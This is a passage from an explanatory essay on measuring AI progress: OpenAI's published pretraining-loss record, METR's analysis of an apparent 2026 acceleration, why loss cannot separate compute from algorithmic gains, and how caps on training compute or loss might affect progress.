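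Still, a modest correction can matter. Growth rates are logarithms, so replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter. An estimate of 2 would fall to 1.5, which still implies an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which doesn't. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements needed for the calculation. These would correct only the estimate of past progress, and Josephson also worries that AI researchers with fixed hardware might not find the next big idea.

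### OpenAI's loss record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. He proposed that developers use pretraining loss in shared safety standards.

The evaluation group METR found a sharp bend in the trend of pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. When loss falls by 0.156, the probability a model gives to the correct token typically rises by 17 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a fall of 0.022. METR later gave a range of four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend, according to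 Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Part of the bend could be an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits its test set is small. But the change in tokenization came well before the bend. The bend could also reflect recent models training on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that openly available models' losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly, so the use of code may not matter much.

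If the bend is real, did it come from new ideas or from more compute? The scaling law shows why the record can't settle this. If a method cuts the compute needed by a factor g, a model trained with C FLOP has a loss of

L = E + k(gC)^(−α).

Loss depends on algorithmic efficiency g and compute C only through their product, gC. A hundredfold rise in gC could come from a hundred times the compute, algorithms a hundred times as efficient, or tenfold increases in both. If gC grows steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly as it approaches the floor E, so the bend suggests that gC began to grow faster. We can't tell from the bend whether compute or algorithmic efficiency was responsible.

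OpenAI's chart shows dates but not compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Dates are a poor substitute because a later model may have used less compute, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues happened with those two models. Even with the FLOP figures, we could not fully separate the effect of ideas from that of compute if g grows with C. To separate them, OpenAI would also have to train small models with its 2026 methods, as in Davidson's proposed test.

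One explanation is that ideas and compute arrived together. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model codenamed Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and quickly used compute it had not yet put into larger runs. As in the example of a company that skips a model, researchers might have found each idea on time, but the improvements would have appeared in the record together.

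gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, not an established account. It fits Mowshowitz's observation that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also fits a comparison with Anthropic, which published its own loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR finds a less clear acceleration there, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

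Techkoll reports that two measures of what the models can do, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, also show no break in early 2026 to match the bend. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which can change benchmark scores without much change in loss. The reverse happened in 2024, when reasoning models raised capability scores but left loss almost unchanged.

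### Limits on training

Scale dependence makes a cap on training compute more effective. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, so after five years a run at the limit would match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using today's methods. Its supporters therefore also want to restrict research. If the compute needed halves only every 13 months, the five-year equivalent is about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth as much, and the case for restricting research is weaker. This calculation is rough because Forethought's 13-month figure applies at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

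The reverse policy, letting training runs grow while slowing research on algorithms, looks less promising. A plan called AI 2040 would do this, with runs growing to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought doubts that it would work, because larger runs would make the missing ideas more valuable and easier to notice.

A cap on pretraining also leaves developers free to improve the models they already have. Pachocki's proposal would limit loss instead of compute, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov estimated how much progress would still be possible, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same held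 for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would, especially once a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods.

A temporary cap could even cause a sudden jump. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Once the cap was lifted, they could apply several years of improvements all at once to a much larger training run.
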